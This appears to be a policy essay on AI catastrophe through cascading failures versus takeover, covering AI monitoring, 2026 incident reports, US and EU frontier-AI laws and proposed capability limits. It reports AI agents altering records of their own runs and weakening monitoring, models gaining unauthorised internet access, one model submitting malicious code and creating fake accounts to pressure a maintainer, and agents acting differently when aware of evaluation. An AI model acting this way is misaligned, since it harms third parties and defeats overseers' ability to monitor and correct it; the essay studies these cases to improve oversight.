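A deliberate plan would also be hard for current models to conceal. When the British institute told models to leave something out of their written reasoning, the models struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute thinks monitoring still works well for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments in which researchers made a model act more as it would in ordinary use by changing its internal activity. But the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If a much more capable AI did time a series of shocks, the series would be a single plan, and Barber's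 idea would not describe it correctly.

### When AI is both the hazard and the repair crew

The simple model of depletion treats shocks and recovery as separate quantities. This is reasonable for most firms, because the services that help them recover don't cause the shocks. But AI can do both, since it increasingly writes software, monitors other AI systems and helps fix what breaks. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that when developers use models to monitor training, people review only part of what the models flag.

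The earlier system loses 20 units of capacity in each shock and recovers 5 a week, so it can just withstand a shock every four weeks. If AI doubles its recovery rate, it can withstand shocks twice as often. If a fault then disables the AI, but the people who used to do the work are still there and still know how, recovery falls back to 5 a week and the system is no worse off than before AI. If most of them have left and the rest can manage only 2 a week, the system regains just 8 units between shocks four weeks apart, and a starting capacity of 100 runs out at the eighth shock. The fault that disabled the AI might also be causing the shocks.

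AI can raise coping capacity and make it more fragile at the same time. For example, Anthropic used AI agents to search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

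Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. At five minutes each, the review would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work, and no human team could have done it in a few weeks. Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. But the transcripts largely recorded the behaviour of Claude models, and if the reviewer shared a blind spot with them, it would have reported the same thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar problem, since it includes Claude's review of the assessment of how dangerous Claude models might be.

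An AI might also act against the people or programs watching it. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

Faults that disable their own remedy are older than language models. On 4 October 2021 a mistaken command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The repair took so long partly because the failure had also disabled tools engineers would normally have used to diagnose it. Barber's definition covers such cases, because it does not require the source of stress and the means of coping to be separate. But it is hard to apply, because a manager who lists threats and reserves separately has to put AI on both lists, and help that depends on AI is of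 little use against a fault in AI.

### What is left after a collapse

When a firm fails, courts can divide its assets, competitors can serve its customers and other employers can hire its staff. When East Germany collapsed, it had help from West Germany. As the frame of reference on Barber's grid widens from local to global, less outside help is available. Humanity as a whole has none, so any survivors would have to rebuild from whatever was left.

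Most researchers who have studied whether survivors of a global catastrophe could recover think they probably could. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. He adds that farming arose independently in several parts of the world, so people who lost it would have a good chance of developing it again. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the population, the last of which would leave about 800,000 people. She thought none of the three was likely to lead directly to extinction within a few decades.

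One of her reasons is that survivors would inherit the supplies of the dead. If one person in ten thousand survived, a stock of food that would have lasted everyone a month would last the survivors more than 800 years, so spoilage and distance would become problems long before quantity did.

But recovering from a collapse is harder than surviving it. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries that people are using up the easily reached coal that a second industrial revolution might need. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that many past collapses were less terrible than their reputation, and that some left ordinary people healthier because they could farm for themselves and no longer had to support a ruling class. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people now rely on supply chains they could not replace and some states have nuclear weapons.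 Nobody has seen a worldwide industrial economy collapse, so all of these writers have to reason from disasters that struck one region or a farming society, and I take their optimism as no more than a reasonable guess.

The cause of an AI catastrophe might outlast the disaster, a possibility that work on wars and plagues does not cover. Unlike a plague, which eventually ends, an AI that had taken over would still be there to stop people from rebuilding. If society instead collapsed under accumulated damage, as Kasirzadeh imagines, the power stations and chip factories that AI needs would probably stop working too, leaving the survivors free of it.

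Barber's condition that both routes lead to the same end state faces a serious problem if people are more likely to recover from a collapse than from a takeover. If they would recover from 90% of collapses but from no takeover, a collapse would have to be ten times as likely as a takeover to pose the same existential risk.

Collapses that people survive could still matter a great deal. Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, and gives war between great powers as an example. A cascading discontinuity set could easily be a risk factor. People recovering from one would have less money and attention for controlling dangerous AI, and governments might take risks with AI that they would otherwise refuse. This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend.

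### Failures that teach

Small failures use up reserves, but people also learn from them, so how dangerous the failures are depends heavily on how much people learn from each. If a reserve of 100 never refills, five losses of 20 exhaust it. If people learn enough from each failure to make the next loss a tenth smaller, seven losses exhaust it. If they make each loss a quarter smaller than the last, the losses never add up to more than 80, and the system survives indefinitely.

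Organizations do not always learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a national system, still in operation, that lets pilots report such mistakes confidentially.

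NASA's managers did much worse with their own near misses. On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle landed safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Then a seal failed on Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

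Experiments by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, suggest one reason why near misses can have different effects. People became more careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, but less careful when they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, because it seemed to show that they were safe. The United pilots could hardly have taken the second view after coming so close to a mountain, but someone who finds a slightly burnt seal on a shuttle that has landed safely could take either.

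AI also had a near miss in July 2026. UK AISI had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

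The attempt did no real-world harm, but the institute still treated it as serious and paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work around the end of September. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. This response is much closer to aviation's than to NASA's handling of the seals.

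People have been slower to learn other lessons. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. People also cannot learn from a failure they have not noticed. All four incidents Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet. The January incident could have exposed this problem at once, but nobody noticed the incident for about seven months.

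People can also notice a failure and explain it away. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence that the model's aims are wrong, even if it appeared to think that nothing was real. An evaluator could easily dismiss it instead as a model playing along with a game.

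Another difficulty is that developers respond to an AI's failures by training it, which changes the hazard, whereas a mountain stays the same however many pilots learn to avoid it. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness was the main reason, people may have learned less from the summer's failures than the better results suggest. Google's accidental penalty shows how this can happen, since it made the model say less about shortcuts without reducing its use of them.

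Learning from failures is still the best reason to doubt that small AI failures will simply accumulate. It is much less reassuring when failures stay hidden, or when corrections only change how a model behaves while people are watching.

### When nothing fails

Gradual disempowerment needs no mishap, so it does not fit Barber's definition. Counting each decision that people hand over to AI as an event would make it fit, but the definition would then also cover the replacement of horses by cars and nearly every other large social change. That would make the label too broad to be useful. Van Notten's term "gradual discontinuity" describes such changes better.

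Changes in people's ability to oversee AI are a small example of the same thing. People check on a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Until recently, the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out its reasoning would have taken a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra can do this for problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Nobody would record this improvement in mathematics as an incident, but it lets the model do more of its thinking where people can't read it.

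In May 2026, UK AISI warned that much of the oversight of AI rested on foundations likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties they tracked were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Barber's framework can account for part of this. Oversight helps people cope with AI failures, so its erosion reduces their capacity to cope, as the loss of Soviet backing reduced East Germany's. The framework is much less useful if people can still cope with shocks but lose their influence over what the economy and the state are for.

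### What the comparison is still good for

Barber's habit of looking for weaknesses before imagining events applies to AI catastrophe better than the cascading set does. A hospital with only one backup generator is vulnerable to both accidents and deliberate attacks. An AI choosing when to act would look for the same weak points that a careful manager would list, so the list is useful whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

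The cascading set still describes AI systems well when they fail for related reasons without a common plan. Anthropic's four incidents are a minor example. None was serious enough to overwhelm anything, and someone who judged each by its harm might not have investigated further. Asking how the incidents were related leads to the misconfigured tests, and then to the question of what else depends on the same partner or setup.

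The idea is also a reason to measure reserves as well as count failures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes something of this kind for one reserve, the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning. Developers would regularly publish a small set of indicators, and independent evaluators could spot a decline in that ability before an incident revealed it. The choice of indicators would matter a great deal, because one that counted how often a model mentioned cheating would have shown a 61% improvement in Google's training run.

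## What laws and defences aimed at one form miss in the other

California, New York and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models. Both American laws define a catastrophe as the result of a single incident, while the EU's definition can include harm that builds up. A developer can therefore comply with both American laws without looking for a cascading discontinuity set.

### What the definitions cover

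The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

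- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks, and follow it.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators amended it to specify harm from a single incident, as California's law does. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so an AI-driven crash could erase a trillion dollars in stock market value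 without meeting the financial threshold.

The EU's AI Act contains neither a casualty figure nor a single-incident test. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that can spread "at scale across the value chain" and has a significant impact on the European market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This could easily cover harm that passes from one sector to another. But the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That excludes much of what worries Vredenburgh, who expects harm from weaker systems already installed throughout the economy, although other parts of the Act regulate some of those systems.

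The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply. Its safety chapter comes closer to Barber's idea than either American law. The chapter lists compounding or cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse among the features that help make a risk systemic, and it gives concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider. But the four risks developers must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the first three closely resemble the American list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

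Company frameworks also mostly focus on sudden harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a capability only if the severe harm it could cause would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The same revision dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to OpenAI's other policies, but that September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on whether the weapons are novel.

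All these thresholds apply to one model at a time, so twenty models with the same flaw could each fall just short of a threshold.

### Forty hospitals

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's computers. It finds passwords there that let it into a second hospital, and so on, until it has disrupted 40 hospitals over 300 days. Each intrusion costs $30 million and leaves two patients seriously injured. Together, the intrusions cost $1.2 billion and seriously injure 80 people, which is above both American thresholds, but each intrusion is far below them.

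Whether SB 53 covers the danger of such a series depends on what "single incident" means, and neither state's law defines it. A developer's lawyers could argue that each hospital break-in was a separate incident, making forty in all. The state could answer that they were all part of one incident because they followed from one escape. The insurers of the World Trade Center spent five years in court over a similar question, whether the two aircraft strikes counted as one event or two.

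How the failures happened would probably matter to a court. If a faulty update disabled all forty hospitals in one morning, it would be natural to call that a single incident, so the wording covers common-cause failures fairly well. A cascade that finished in minutes might also qualify. It is doubtful that the same cascade would qualify if it took ten months, and forty unrelated break-ins that drained the same emergency budget almost certainly would not.

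Under the EU's rules, each intrusion would be a serious incident, because one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough to qualify. The series of intrusions would probably also be a systemic risk if it depended on capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

Removing the word "single" from the definition would still leave out some of the harms Kasirzadeh describes. Disinformation and lost jobs involve none of the three kinds of conduct on the American list, so they would be excluded however much harm they did in total. Gradual disempowerment may cause no injuries or property damage to add up.

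### Is one event a good test?

There is a good case for the American wording. A court can decide whether an incident injured more than 50 people, but it would struggle to decide how much public trust a country had lost or what share of that loss one company's model had caused. Developers also have limited time to assess risks, and a law that covered every social effect of AI could leave them less time for engineered pandemics. Victims of smaller harms, such as a hospital, can still sue for their losses under ordinary law.

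Fifty deaths is also a very low threshold compared with human extinction. A collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 would almost certainly include incidents that crossed it. So the definition is more likely to miss the early part of a build-up than all of it.

Unfortunately, the early part of a cascade is when people can still intervene cheaply. The law's wording can also lead developers to put effort in the wrong place. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion incident from 1% to 0.5%, saving an average of $10 million a year. The second prevents thirty incidents a year that cost $10 million each, saving $300 million a year, but only the first reduces a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

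Clear wording doesn't guarantee enforcement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. That would be a problem under any definition, but slow harm is probably less likely to make the news or alarm an employee.

One compromise would keep the thresholds but add together all causally linked incidents involving the same model within twelve months. Reinsurers do something similar when they treat all of a storm's damage within a set period, often 72 hours, as one loss. The forty hospitals would then cross the injury threshold at the twenty-sixth hospital, about six months after the first and with fourteen still to come. More importantly, the developer would have had to consider such a series in advance. Lawyers would still argue about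 which incidents were linked, but investigators can at least look for evidence of a link, such as a reused password.

Neither state is likely to make that change soon. California's Department of Technology must review the law every year, but only the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers. The office that administers New York's law can recommend any amendment in its annual reports, but the first isn't due until 2028.

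### Reporting small failures

In both American laws, the duty to report incidents could do the most to reveal a build-up of small failures, because its threshold is much lower.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
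| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, which include one death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Varies with the harm |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two of the European deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

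A reporting deadline measured in days can't stop a blackout that spreads in half a minute, but it could help with the hospitals. By the time the first report was due, the agent would have reached two more hospitals under California's rule, but would not yet have reached the second hospital under New York's. This assumes that the developer noticed the problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January 2026 incident.

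Most near misses, however, fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 losses of control during testing. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the state's claim that hundreds of agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. If nobody was physically hurt, the law's category for loss of control doesn't apply, and an incident would be reportable only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

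An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was injured. It would have been a better source of early warnings than the list legislators later copied from California.

Reports also have to reach people who can use them. Both states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals once a year. The states may pass individual reports to other public bodies, but neither law requires them to warn other developers, the kind of warning that was missing before the TWA crash in 1974. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank. But New York's office must consider sending the reports it receives to the attorney general, whereas NASA, which collects pilots' reports, has no power to punish pilots. A company in New York can be fined up to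 $1 million for failing to report, or $3 million for a repeat offence, but its report may provide evidence for a lawsuit against it.

### Matching defences to mechanisms

An agency depleted by repeated problems needs faster recovery more than larger reserves. If it takes six weeks to resolve the problems that follow each major upgrade of its AI systems, but upgrades arrive every four weeks, it has to skip some upgrades or resolve the problems faster. It can't know which to do until someone records how long each recovery takes.

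To limit cascades, engineers can build networks that split in a planned way. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) applies this idea to the American power grid, with a Chinese attack in mind. The mainland United States has three networks, and in each, utilities support one another so well that most blackouts stay small. In rare cases the same connections spread a failure within seconds, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Stockton proposes preparing to split the networks into multistate "islands", each balancing its own supply and demand. The islands would need little new construction because their boundaries would follow the territories of organisations that already do this balancing. Microgrids, which serve a single base or hospital, are usually too small to include the waterworks that the hospital depends on, and too expensive to build everywhere.

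Stockton acknowledges that an island cannot import power from its neighbours. California and a few other regions would never have enough of their own, so their operators would have to choose which customers to leave without power. Choosing when to separate is harder. Waiting until the grid is visibly failing may be too late, but if the country acts on intelligence, an enemy could trick it into splitting its own grid. Suppose separation costs $2 billion and always prevents a blackout that would cost $50 billion. Separating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of that blackout is above 4%. But an enemy who triggered 25 separations with false warnings would do as much damage as the blackout. Stockton's partial solution is to issue orders in phases, so that operators prepare at the first signs of a threat and separate only if it grows.

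AI agents could work in similar islands, each with its own passwords, its own shared memory and a rehearsed way to cut it off from the rest. Stockton's design doesn't stop malicious software from moving between utilities, and this one has the same limit. Separating the islands also wouldn't help if they all ran on the same flawed model.

Variety protects against shared flaws, but buying from two suppliers isn't enough if both rent the same data centre, as customers of Anthropic and SpaceXAI may have found in September 2026. Someone has to trace what the suppliers depend on. The EU already requires this in finance. Since January 2025, its law on digital resilience has obliged banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and assess the risk of relying on too few. SB 53 imposes its duties on each developer separately, so no one has to work out how many hospitals depend on the same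 model.

Falling capacity is the mechanism for which organisations most need a fallback that works without AI. An admissions office that receives 100 cases an hour might handle 110 with AI but only 60 without it. After a six-hour outage, it would have a backlog of 240 cases. With AI restored, it would reduce the backlog by only 10 cases an hour, so clearing it would take another 24 hours. This assumes that staff work at a steady pace, but in Rudolph and Repenning's model they would slow down as the backlog grew. If the office had decided beforehand which 40 cases an hour could wait or go elsewhere, it could have kept up with the urgent ones. It would also need to practise working without AI, because staff who never do so will not manage 60 cases an hour for long.

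These measures would remove some of the weak points a superintelligence might use, but they would not stop one that could overpower a healthy society. Manual fallbacks would also slow gradual disempowerment a little by keeping some people in jobs that matter.

### Limits on capability

The most direct defence against a sudden takeover is not to build an AI capable of one. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set it, who would check that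 companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Their suggested yardstick, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki's next range of interest is 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is standard, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the next range is around 2.

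This has one advantage over the American laws, which identify frontier models by the computing power used to make them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power because much recent progress seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A limit based on computing power would miss that progress.

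Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The clearest is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would also work harder on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Finally, each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable across companies. Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the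 companies.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen 52% as fast as among the best of these models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the figure applies to the leading companies' models, and it could be too low for them if a cap made every company concentrate on reinforcement learning.

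Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but give an example of how to cheat. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler version, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

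Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would go on discovering better training methods while the cap kept them from using these fully. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, a cap that cut progress to 52% of that rate would leave models about 13 points below the trend after two years. If the cap then ended, or one company broke it, much of that gap could close very quickly, causing the kind of sudden jump in capability that the cap was meant to prevent. They still think the extra time would probably be worth it, and they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

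Even a perfectly enforced limit would do little about slow harm, because companies could still install models just below it in every office, court and army. Altman and Brockman's condition that people must still be able to monitor the models is more useful than the number, provided someone keeps checking that the condition is met after the models are in use.

### When defences conflict

Having only a few AI developers would make limits easier to agree on and inspect, but it would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of building a model with a serious fault. The chance that at least one model is faulty rises to about 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. The chance that all of them are faulty falls to 1 in 8,000 with three and is negligible with ten.

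People should want few AI developers if a single faulty model could take over the world, but many if the danger is that hospitals and power grids lose every AI service at once. The case for many is weaker in practice because developers' faults aren't independent, so their services could still fail together.

Concentration would also speed up gradual disempowerment if it left one company or government in charge of the AI that everyone else needed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they set out their limits, Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. But competition also gives each company a reason to break a limit before its rivals do. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and few companies will do that repeatedly if nobody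 else does.

Variety also makes oversight harder. Ten different models need ten sets of tests, and what inspectors learn about one may not apply to the next. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so a hospital that avoids the largest developers for variety may end up with a model that has had much less scrutiny. For checking AI systems, ordinary software and trained people may be a better source of variety than another language model. They are slower but less likely to share the mistakes of the system they are checking.
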